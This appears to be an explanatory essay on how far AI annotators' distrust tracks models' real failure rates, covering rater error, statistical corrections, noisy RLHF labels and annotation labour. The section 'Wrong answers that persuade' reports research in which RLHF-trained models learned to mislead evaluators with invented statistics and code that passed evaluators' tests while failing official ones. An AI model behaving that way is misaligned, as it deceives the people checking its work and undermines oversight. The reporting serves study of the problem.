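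Some users ask a lot of hard questions. In the example above, a user's failure rate is 2% plus 38% of the share of their prompts that are hard, which comes to 9.6% if 20% of their prompts are hard and 21% if half are. A tax lawyer who consults a chatbot only when she is stuck may ask a mix of questions much like an annotator's, and the annotator's warning could be about right for her. People also ask hard questions without realising it, because a question that is hard for a model, such as where to change trains, can look easy to a person.

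Errors are stronger evidence that a model is unreliable when an annotator finds them without trying. If a model fails on 2% of everyday questions, the chance that it gets four or more out of 20 wrong is only about 6 in 10,000, but with 20 hard prompts and a 40% failure rate, the chance is 98%. The woman who rates AI Overviews was checking health answers, and nobody had told her to make the model fail. Her complaints are therefore stronger evidence than the same complaints from an adversarial project would be, unless Google sent her those answers because it already doubted them.

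Four errors in 20 outputs are still too few to draw a conclusion from if a reporter has looked for the annotators who saw the most errors, since about twelve in 20,000 annotators would see that many by chance.

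## Whether annotators can tell when a model is wrong

An annotator can misjudge a model's output in two ways. Accepting a wrong output (undercorrection) makes the model look better than it is, while rejecting a right one (overcorrection) makes it look worse. Whether her distrust overstates or understates the failure rate depends on how likely she is to make each mistake and how often the model is wrong.

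### An experiment with 2,784 checkers

Beck and colleagues measured both mistakes in the paid task that followed their survey of attitudes to AI. They showed 2,784 American workers on Prolific tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker had to mark as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the supposed AI readings themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right figures.

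After a short tutorial, all the workers saw the same ten tables. The first three readings were all correct for some workers and all incorrect for the others. Beck and colleagues scored only the remaining seven readings, four of which were wrong. Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a reading, and half could win a small bonus for accuracy.

The workers judged about two-thirds of the scored readings correctly. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong scope. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, while tossing a coin would have caught half.

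Lack of knowledge also made workers reject a right answer. One reading, from a BlackBerry report, was correct, but to see this workers had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Only 21% accepted it. On the hardest material, workers rejected a right reading much more often (79%) than a wrong one (31%). Each figure seems to rest on a single table, so neither is a good estimate for specialist questions in general. Workers did far better on ordinary right readings. If each kind of error appeared once among the scored tables, they must have accepted about 90% of the other two right readings.

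Workers who had to type in a correct figure rejected fewer readings and let more errors through. Some may have noticed an error but accepted the reading anyway to avoid typing a correction. The effect was small, and accuracy did not fall, because these workers also rejected fewer correct readings. Still, if a vendor makes raters justify every rejection, a rater may know about more errors than she reports. The bonus made no meaningful difference.

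Workers who were given three wrong AI readings at the start treated the next seven much as other workers did. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers' opinions of AI may have been too firm for three tables to change, or that they may have judged each table separately. Many workers may also have missed some of the early errors. The result is some evidence that early errors don't bias a rater's later judgments, but the ten tables took only about nine minutes, and annotators may work with a model for months.

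### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Among the 1,230 workers who answered the survey, those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct readings. Overall, they were more accurate.

The differences were modest. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, compares the more favourable half of the workers with the more sceptical half, after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The results imply that if the sceptics missed 30% of errors, similar workers in the other half would miss about 37%, and that if the sceptics rejected 35% of correct readings, the others would reject about 32%.

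In the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The thesis gives this claim less support. In its analysis, the gap in missed errors between the fastest quarter of workers and everyone else was nearly twice the gap between the keener and more sceptical halves, and one gap between ethnic groups was larger still. But dividing workers into only two halves may hide a bigger difference between the keenest and the most sceptical.

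The survey came before the task, so the sceptics cannot have formed their views from the errors in it. The experiment therefore suggests that people who distrust AI are somewhat better at catching its errors. It doesn't show that catching errors leads people to distrust AI, as the Guardian's raters say happened to them.

The sceptics' advantage is also partly due to the choice of test items. Four of the seven readings were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted everything.

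A hypothetical sceptic catches 70% of errors and rejects 25% of right answers, while a hypothetical enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 15%. The table shows how each would do on models with different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy | Share the sceptic rejects | Share the enthusiast rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 84% | 27% | 17% |
| 20% | 74% | 80% | 34% | 24% |
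| 57% (as in the experiment) | 72% | 71% | 51% | 41% |
| 80% | 71% | 65% | 61% | 51% |

A sceptic is more accurate than an enthusiast only if the model is wrong more than half the time. If the experiment had included one error in every 20 readings, the same people, with the same habits, might have made enthusiasts look like better judges of AI.

Accuracy counts missing an error and rejecting a right answer as equally bad, but one often does more harm than the other. In 100 answers from a model with a 5% failure rate, the sceptic would on average catch half an error more than the enthusiast and wrongly reject nine or ten more right answers. She would still be the better checker of answers about medicines if missing an error did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. But a person can be useful as a safety check and still greatly exaggerate how often the model fails.

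### Correcting a rater's count

If the sceptic rated 1,000 answers from a model that was wrong 5% of the time, she would reject about 35 of the 50 wrong answers and 238 of the 950 right ones. She could sincerely tell her family that more than a quarter of the model's answers were bad, although only about one in eight of those she rejected would be wrong.

Epidemiologists know this problem from screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to adjust it. Let f be the model's true failure rate, d the share of wrong answers that a rater rejects, and o the share of right answers that she rejects. The share of all answers that she rejects is then

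r = f × d + (1 − f) × o.

Solving for f gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

f = (r − o) / (d − o).

For the sceptic, this is (0.2725 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.05, the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the same formula for estimating a model's failure rate when another program judges its answers, and the formula works the same way when the judge is a person.

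An uncorrected count can be too low as well as too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out where it changes from one to the other. If u is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts, her count overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below

o / (o + u)

and understates it when the true rate is above that. For the sceptic, the turning point is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%, so her count is too high for any model that is right most of the time. A more cautious rater might reject only 1% of right answers but miss half of the wrong ones. Her turning point is about 2%, so she would understate the failure rate of most models that people complain about.

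The correction requires knowing d and o. A vendor can estimate them by putting answers it knows to be right or wrong into the rater's queue, but the rater usually can't do this herself. When failures are rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected failure rate. Suppose the sceptic rejects 25 of 100 answers known to be right. Her true overcorrection rate could easily be 17%, in which case the corrected failure rate would be 19%, not 5%. It could also be above 27%, which would make the corrected failure rate negative. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 answers already known to be right or wrong are needed to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, even with unlimited ratings of other answers.

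According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when a judge is little better than chance, because d − o is then close to zero. If d is 31% and o is 25%, raising the share of rejected answers by one percentage point raises the estimated failure rate by about 17 points. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails completely when d equals o, because the judge is then as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one.

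The values of d and o may also change from one kind of answer to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to an automated judge that compared reviews. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviews and assumed the rates were the same for comparisons between two human reviews, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". The same assumption is probably false for annotators, since the workers checking emissions tables caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. Measuring how well a rater spots wrong dates would not show how to correct her verdicts on drug doses.

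### Subjects that raters do not know

Gemini's raters are no longer supposed to skip specialised prompts, so a doctor may have to judge an answer about law, an example from Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. That doctor is in much the same position as the Prolific workers who had to judge the BlackBerry table.

People who know little about a subject may reject an answer that sounds odd and approve one that sounds normal, whether or not it is true. The Arkansas evaluator who called the advice about ginkgo "completely false" rejected an answer that some medical guidelines support, while the woman who rates AI Overviews described colleagues who approved health answers uncritically. Because developers train chatbots to write fluently, a chatbot's wrong answers usually sound normal. In specialist subjects, raters therefore probably approve wrong answers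 more often than they reject correct ones.

Annotators who miss many of a model's errors can judge it much too favourably. If a model gets 20% of tax law questions wrong, and a rater rejects 35% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, she will reject 11% of all its answers, little more than half the true failure rate. A tax lawyer who rated the same answers might be far more alarmed.

Too little time has a similar effect. In Beck's thesis, if the fastest quarter of workers let 40% of errors through, similar workers in the slower three-quarters would let through about 27%. Within that slower group, taking longer made little difference. The workers chose their own pace, so the fastest may have been the least careful. Many annotators, however, have to meet time targets they think are too short for accurate work. The Prolific workers had everything they needed on one screen and spent about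 50 seconds on a typical table. Checking a medical claim can take longer because it can mean finding a study, reading it and deciding whether it applies.

A rater who had no time to check a model's answers may distrust the model partly because she suspects she missed errors. Her suspicion may be reasonable, but her error count cannot include the errors she missed.

### Wrong answers that persuade

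Training can also make errors harder to notice. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve, and people sometimes approve wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by asking people to judge the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version produced each output.

In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

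After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators also judged the outputs less accurately. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% when the researchers trained the model on evaluations of similar arguments, and from 47% to 70% when they trained it on general preferences between chatbots. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

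The models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. They invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and they no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator had written but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the version from before RLHF. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct instead of to win approval, and these misled people much less often.

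If an evaluator goes from accepting 41% of a model's wrong answers to accepting 65%, she notices 35 of every 100 errors instead of 59. The model would seem to her to make about 40% fewer errors, even if its failure rate had not changed. So when annotators say that a model has become more reliable over the months, it may instead have become more persuasive.

The exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. The models had about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, and developers have since added rubrics and automatic checks that depend less on quick human judgments. Only ten people judged the programs. But the experiment relied on ordinary human weaknesses, and later research has found similar ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating several language models over three rounds relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations,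 all of which a wrong answer can have.

Annotators' confidence is also a weak sign that they are right. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people judged the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. They gave relatively high marks to hasty generalisations, which draw a conclusion from too few cases, and to false dilemmas, which offer two options when there are more. They were about as confident in their judgments when a comment contained a fallacy as when it didn't. Their judgments also depended on whether a comment was labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both, and the labels affected people more than they affected language models. Annotators nearly always know they are reading a model's output, so their ratings may partly reflect what they already think of AI.

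### From noticed errors to a belief about a rate

Most annotators don't keep a tally of errors, so they estimate the failure rate from memory. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A chatbot's recommendation to put glue on pizza is easier to remember than a sensible recipe. However, annotators can't remember errors they never noticed. The heuristic can therefore make them overestimate how often a model makes obvious blunders and underestimate how often it makes errors that only a specialist would catch.

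People may also react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which participants chose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Some participants predicted business students' performance after admission, and others ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw how past forecasts by the model, the human, both or neither compared with the true results.

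The model was more accurate in every experiment. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced participants' confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one.

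Some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the first airline experiment with 1,036 people instead of 410. Chance could explain the reluctance of participants who had seen the model win in the smaller experiment, but not the same reluctance in the larger one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings may be compatible. Dietvorst's participants also began with more confidence in the model than in the human, and this difference disappeared only after they saw the model's forecasts. If so, annotators should be more averse to models than the public is, because they see models at work every day. The Prolific workers who saw three wrong readings at the start did not become more suspicious. However, nobody asked them to choose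 between the AI and a person, and they may have missed some of the errors, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast.

Algorithm aversion might be stronger in people whose work a model could replace. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, but they advise caution because the comparison is across separate experiments. Writers and other professionals who rate a chatbot's output on tasks from their old jobs may judge its mistakes more harshly than their own.

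But people can lose confidence in a model without overestimating how often it fails. In the first student experiment, a forecast earned a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the student's true rank. The model's forecasts did so about 18% of the time and the participants' about 14%. Anyone who watched the model and concluded that it was usually wrong by that standard was right. The mistake was to bet on the human, who was wrong even more often. Similarly, an annotator may be right about how often a chatbot fails and still give her family bad advice if they stop using it and rely on a less accurate source.

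## Whether poor annotation work makes a model unreliable

Some annotators distrust models because of how the labels are made, not because of the answers they have seen. The history graduate thought that raters' feedback was too poor for any model to learn from properly. Programmers call the general idea "garbage in, garbage out". Applied to annotation, the argument runs:

1. Annotators work in a hurry and from poor instructions.
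2. Their labels are therefore often wrong.
3. A model trained on wrong labels is unreliable.
4. Users therefore get wrong answers.

If every step held, someone who had only labelled photographs could predict a model's failure without seeing any of its outputs. Annotators know a lot about the first step and something about the second, but they rarely see what happens after that.

### Fieldwork on annotation

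Surveys have recorded short time limits and poor training, but they can't show what annotators do about them. Several researchers have spent weeks or months watching annotators at work.

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes two annotation centres in India, where one of the researchers spent 160 hours between June and August 2022 and talked with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. On most projects, annotators logged how many tasks they finished each hour, and one team lead told them they could go to lunch only if they had done 25. On a mapping project, a trial suggested that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 or 70. Another team lead expected more errors from annotators who had fallen behind in the morning, because they would rush in the afternoon.

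Accuracy scores affected the labels too. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products matched, but neither she nor her colleagues could tell whether one was a film or a video game. A colleague told her to skip the task because a lower accuracy score would get them a lecture. Skipping avoids a wrong label but removes a hard case from the data.

Poor instructions can cause errors even when annotators have plenty of time. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires between 2019 and 2021. They read 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers. Most of these workers knew little English, the language of many of the instructions. One kept making mistakes with bathroom fittings because the client's categories, which she thought were American,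 didn't match the names she used. Another said a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino reader would. Scheuerman (2025) interviewed and observed data workers, and found that social biases can result when clients' instructions ignore how workers' backgrounds affect their decisions.

In data annotation, an accurate label often means the label the client wants. An engineer at a German company told Miceli and Posada that "noise" was anything that did not fit the guidelines. The Venezuelan platforms checked workers automatically by showing them the same item twice, comparing their answers with existing labels, and treating the most common answer as correct. Workers wrote guides to help one another match the majority. A worker who noticed that the majority was wrong could therefore lose access to the work by labeling the item differently.

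*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from nine months of fieldwork in China. It describes accuracy as something workers have to perform for clients, often by hiding ambiguity. An earlier paper, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), draws on 16 interviews and nine weeks that a co-author spent as an intern at an annotation centre. Clients typically demanded more than 95% accuracy, and some demanded 99%. Workers who fell short could lose pay or have to retrain without pay. Some workers treated a machine's output as the truth, which can put a model's own mistakes into the data meant to correct it.

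Bangladeshi workers interviewed for *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) also described rushed work. Rahman and Sultana spent eight months in Dhaka and Jashore and interviewed 34 people, but only 15 of them did annotation. Others were designers, web developers or trainers. One worker said that clients often halved the time they had originally allowed. Another transcribed recordings by uploading them to YouTube and tidying the automatic captions, which took 20 or 30 minutes instead of two or three hours. Rahman and Sultana did not check the transcripts, so it is unclear whether the clients received worse work.

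### What the fieldwork can establish

This research is good evidence that these practices occur. A researcher who watches an annotator skip a hard case can ask her why and learn that she was protecting her score. But the projects in India, Latin America, China and Bangladesh were not designed to estimate how common each practice is, and none of them reports an independently measured share of wrong labels. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through online workers' groups and then the interviewees' contacts, so guides to the majority answer may be rarer among workers who belong to no group. Much of the annotation work also involved photographs, maps and shopping, where errors may differ from those in rating a chatbot.

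The same fieldwork shows that people in bad conditions can produce careful labels. At one of the Indian centres, three or four annotators worked together on a single shopping bill, each following one child through video of a shop to see which items the family had kept and which the accompanying adult had put back. A manager there told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that the centre's own audit had found 99.5% accuracy. The figure is hardly independent, because he had used it to try to sell the client more quality control, but the centre was at least checking its work. In China, a reviewer, a quality inspector and the client's staff could each send work back. A vendor can treat annotators badly and still deliver accurate labels if it makes them redo the inaccurate ones at their own expense.

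Poor conditions probably make labels worse on average. Developers who had used both platforms and outsourcing companies told Miceli and Posada that the companies cost more but supplied better data, partly because their teams stayed together throughout a project. In Beck's experiment with emissions tables, the fastest workers missed more errors than the rest, although they had chosen their own pace.

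For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts on self-driving cars from six companies and four research institutes. They identified 18 recurring problems, including wrong labels, badly drawn boxes around objects, and datasets with too few scenes at night or in the rain. The experts blamed tired annotators and ambiguous guidelines, among other causes, and said that annotators repeated mistakes when nobody pointed them out. The list excludes problems that came up three times or fewer in the interviews, so it reflects what experts often mention, which may not be what most often goes wrong.

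### Annotators who use AI

An annotator short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, researchers asked 161 workers on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, without mentioning AI. According to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, about a third of the summaries were probably written by AI. The researchers estimated this with a program trained to tell AI summaries from human ones. The program had no information about pasting, but it flagged 55% of the summaries where workers had pasted text and 9% of the others.

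In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the researchers tried to prevent AI use. When they asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image that could not be copied, estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. Asking workers to write "in your own words" had little effect. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed strong signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it.

These figures are old, and summarising is unusually tempting to hand over to AI, but annotators working on leading models have also used it. In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. Some of the projects had more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to lose the job. Reviewers looked for repeated words, certain kinds of punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions banned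 AI-detection software as unreliable and told them not to reveal to suspects what had given them away.

The firings show that some contractors used AI and that reviewers caught some of them. They don't show how many went undetected, or whether the work done with AI was worse. In the Prolific experiment, the AI summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones did (40% against 31%), which is a rough sign of higher quality. The AI summaries were also much more similar to one another than the human ones were.

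That similarity could matter more than the quality. Five tired people will probably make different mistakes, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they may all copy the same one. The risk is greatest when a rater uses a model to check its own answers. Andrew Lauzon, the GlobalLogic rater, said he was told to ask Gemini about things he did not know. If he was rating Gemini at the time, it could have repeated the error he was trying to check, leading him to approve a wrong answer.

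### Random errors and shared errors

Developers can remove many random errors by asking several people to label the same item. Suppose each rater gets 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If five raters vote, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong. The chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

With 11 raters, it falls to about 1.2%. Labels from quite careless people can therefore produce a fairly accurate dataset.

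Voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. In Beck's experiment, 79% of workers rejected a correct figure from a BlackBerry report because they did not know an accounting rule. If a developer had picked five of those workers at random and taken a vote, the majority would have rejected the correct figure about 93% of the time. With more voters, the wrong label would have been almost certain.

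Training has a similar effect even if only one person rates each pair of answers, because a developer fits the reward model to many similar pairs. Suppose careful raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 90% of the time. Under the usual formula, the accurate answer's score will be about 2.2 points higher. If hurried raters then click the wrong button in a random 30% of cases, the accurate answer will win

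0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the comparisons, and its lead will shrink to about 0.7 points. The reward model has become less sure, but it still favours the accurate answer.

If the inaccurate answer is longer and more confident, and 70% of raters prefer it, its score will be about 0.8 points higher than the accurate answer's. Collecting a million more ratings from similar people would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't correct the error. A chapter in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common errors in such ratings. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on hurried evaluations learned to exploit these weaknesses, and became better at persuading people without becoming much more accurate.

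### Experiments with noisy preferences

Researchers have measured the effect of wrong labels by deliberately corrupting some of the training data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels scored 84% on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 80%, replacing half lowered it to 76%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Some random labels are right by chance, so fewer than half the labels were wrong when the model scored 76%.

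The reward model also did about as well as before when the researchers shifted the ratings systematically. This doesn't contradict the claim that shared errors are worse than random ones, because shared errors are harmful when they change which answer is rated higher. If every rater is a little too generous to every answer, the better answers still get the higher ratings.

A small drop in the reward model's quality can lead to a large drop in the chatbot's. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of pairs. They trained one chatbot with the resulting reward model and another with a reward model built from clean data. Another model, standing in for a human expert, judged the answers. The chatbot trained on clean preferences won 74.3% of its comparisons. The one trained on noisy preferences won 48.7%, and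 its answers were getting worse late in training. Training pushes a chatbot towards the answers that score highest, so it tends to find the ones that the reward model overrates.

These experiments probably understate the danger of shared errors, because they mostly use random ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls random flipping a standard protocol. But real errors cluster, and *CleanRM* (2026) argues that a wrong preference can be much more likely for some pairs of answers than for others. A majority vote helps least on the hard pairs, where errors are most common. If five independent raters each make mistakes on 5% of easy pairs, a vote cuts the error rate to about 0.1%. If they make mistakes on 45% of hard pairs, a vote cuts it only to 41%.

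*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human preferences in HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training chatbots, are noisy. That figure doesn't show how often a chatbot trained on them would give wrong answers. People can reasonably disagree about which answer is better, and both answers in a pair may be true. A chatbot also learns most of its facts from huge collections of text before raters compare its answers.

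### Audits, filters and automatic checks

Developers and vendors have ways to catch wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and each of three rounds of review independently catches 70% of the errors that reach it. The first round leaves 30 wrong labels, the second leaves nine and the third leaves about three. But if all 100 errors come from a mistake in the client's guidelines, reviewers who follow the guidelines will approve every one. They may even change labels that annotators got right.

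Audits are good at catching raters who don't try. A rater who chooses at random between two answers has about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten comparisons with known answers right. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers would do worse on such a test. That contractor was probably right to doubt that choosing badly made much difference. If one rater in 100 always chooses the worse answer, and the other 99 choose the better one 80% of the time, the better answer still wins 79.2% of comparisons. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot is harder to catch with an audit, because the chatbot may get all ten comparisons right.

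Some annotation work includes its own checks. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a mathematician who wrote problems for an annotation platform explained that other mathematicians had to approve every problem and its answer. Reviewing made up half the tasks and paid $25 an hour, half the advertised rate. This arrangement annoyed the workers, but it probably improved the data.

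Developers can also filter or correct doubtful labels after collecting them. *CleanRM* proposes using a small set of trustworthy preferences to correct for errors in a much larger set. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that reward models did worse when the comparisons were less clear, and suggests that developers may need to remove ambiguous ones. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues see a drawback in this, because they think developers could learn the most about the world a model has to deal with from ambiguous cases. A developer that discards every question on which raters disagree may get a model that is dependable on easy questions but poorly prepared for hard ones.

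Training on tasks that a computer can check avoids relying on raters' opinions. A program can run a model's code, or compare its answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and reward the model only if it is right. But somebody still has to supply the correct solutions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models did measurably worse even when only 20–30% of these solutions were wrong. With half of them wrong, several algorithms intended to improve training still performed 3.1–7.3% worse than the ordinary method with clean data. Automatic checks remove some of the ways in which poor annotation can harm a model, but they make the remaining human work more important. They also offer less help with questions that have no checkable answer, such as how to comfort someone who is grieving.

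### Google's statement about ratings

Google told the Guardian that ratings do not directly alter its models. If that is true of all its raters' work, the garbage-in argument fails at the third step for Google, because the company doesn't train its models on their labels.

However, the word "directly" does not rule out indirect influence. Kirn Gill, for example, compares search results from two versions of Google's algorithm. If Google releases the version that raters prefer, the ratings have determined which version the public gets without altering either one. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, a short article for a search engine trade publication, Schwartz (2026) describes Google's raters as helping to "test and improve" its search and AI results, which is compatible with Google's statement.

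Google also called ratings one of many aggregated measures, which is more reassuring, but only about random errors. Averaging thousands of ratings makes one careless rater's mistakes unimportant. But the woman who rates AI Overviews said that colleagues approved health answers uncritically, and if many raters do that, the average will be too favourable. Google's statement also doesn't apply to other developers. According to Cox, OpenAI's contractors rate and criticise answers to improve the chatbot.

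### Labels used for evaluation

Developers use labels both to train models and to test them. A wrong training label can make a model worse, and errors in the test labels can hide the problem. A good test may reveal the problem before users encounter it, so that the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release.

Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, and the people who wrote the answer key share a popular misconception that makes 50 of its answers wrong. The first model answers all 1,000 questions correctly. The second shares the misconception and gets those 50 questions wrong.

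| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the misconception | 100% | 95% |
| Model with the misconception | 95% | 100% |

The developer would release the worse model and believe that it never failed.

Random mistakes in the answer key usually have the opposite effect, making a good model look worse than it is. If 5% of the key is wrong at random, a perfect model will score only 95%. A model can't learn to match random mistakes in a test it hasn't seen, but it can easily match mistakes that annotators share, especially if the same annotators, or people following the same guidelines, also labelled its training data. Munir and colleagues point out that researchers use supposedly correct labels, or "ground truth", both to train models and to test them.

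A developer can guard against this by having qualified people check the test answers independently. If a doctor corrected the 50 health answers, the developer could see which model was better. Checking a test of 1,000 questions takes much less work than checking hundreds of thousands of training labels, so a developer can have a good test even if the annotators who produce the training data work in poor conditions.

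Annotators' complaints about careless rating can therefore matter even if Google never trains a model on the ratings. If raters approved health answers uncritically, and Google used their ratings to measure the quality of AI Overviews, the summaries would have seemed more accurate than they were. Google could then have been sincerely mistaken about the summaries' failure rate. The rater's complaint would be a good reason to ask who had checked the company's figure, though it wouldn't reveal the true rate.

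## Whether staff distrust has tracked real failures in other workplaces

No published study appears to have compared annotators' distrust with the failure rates of the models they work on. Researchers have made similar comparisons for hospitals, public companies and dangerous workplaces, using official records of failures. Workplaces with unhappier staff tended to do worse, but the link is usually weak and exists partly because staff react to failures that have already happened.

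### Hospital staff and deaths

In an annual survey, England's National Health Service (NHS) asks its staff whether they would be happy with the standard of care where they work if a friend or relative needed treatment. This question resembles what the Guardian's raters discuss with their families. Imperial College London's *Staff satisfaction at hospitals may affect the quality of patient care* describes how Richard Pinder and colleagues compared more than 60,000 responses from 2009 with mortality at 147 general hospitals. They measured mortality as each hospital's deaths divided by the number expected for patients like those it had treated.

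Hospitals whose staff were happier with the care tended to have lower mortality, but the rank correlation was only between −0.2 and −0.3. In a random pair of hospitals, the one whose staff were happier with the care would have the lower mortality about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some staff may have been repeating their hospital's reputation rather than reporting what they had seen on the wards, since the answers of administrative and support staff tracked mortality about as well as those of doctors. Staff were also poor judges of their own work. About 86% were satisfied with the care they personally gave, and their satisfaction had no clear relationship with mortality. If annotators are similar, a rater's opinion of her colleagues' work may be more informative than her opinion of her own.

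*How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality* (Borrelli, Birch and Spencer, 2023) made a similar comparison for 128 NHS hospital organisations between April 2016 and March 2019. If 10% more of an organisation's staff would recommend its care, its mortality was only about 0.3% lower on average. Staff recommendations, response rates and dates together explained about 4% of the variation in mortality. Staff recommendations were still more closely related to mortality than patient recommendations, which had no significant relationship with it. On average, 95.5% of patients recommended their hospital, so recommendation rates differed little between good hospitals and bad ones.

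Neither comparison shows whether distrust came before the deaths or after them. Badgett, Jonker and Xirasagar (2020), in *Hospital workforce engagement and inpatient mortality rate*, looked into this using NHS survey questions from 2012 to 2018 about enthusiasm for the job, not about the quality of care. After they adjusted for the previous year's mortality, a hospital organisation that scored one point higher on the five-point scale had about 4% lower mortality in the same year. One point is a large difference, equivalent to every member of staff moving from "sometimes" to "often". Enthusiasm explained only about 1% of the variation in mortality beyond what the previous year's mortality explained. Higher mortality also predicted lower enthusiasm in the same year and the next.

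People who want hospitals to listen to staff often cite Mid Staffordshire, an NHS organisation where care failed badly in the late 2000s. According to *The friends and family test*, a study of why NHS staff do or don't recommend their employers, inquiries found that emergency department staff had raised concerns that were ignored. But one disaster can't show how many hospitals with worried staff were safe. The comparisons across more than a hundred hospitals are better evidence because researchers didn't choose those hospitals for their scandals.

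### Employees' reviews and corporate misconduct

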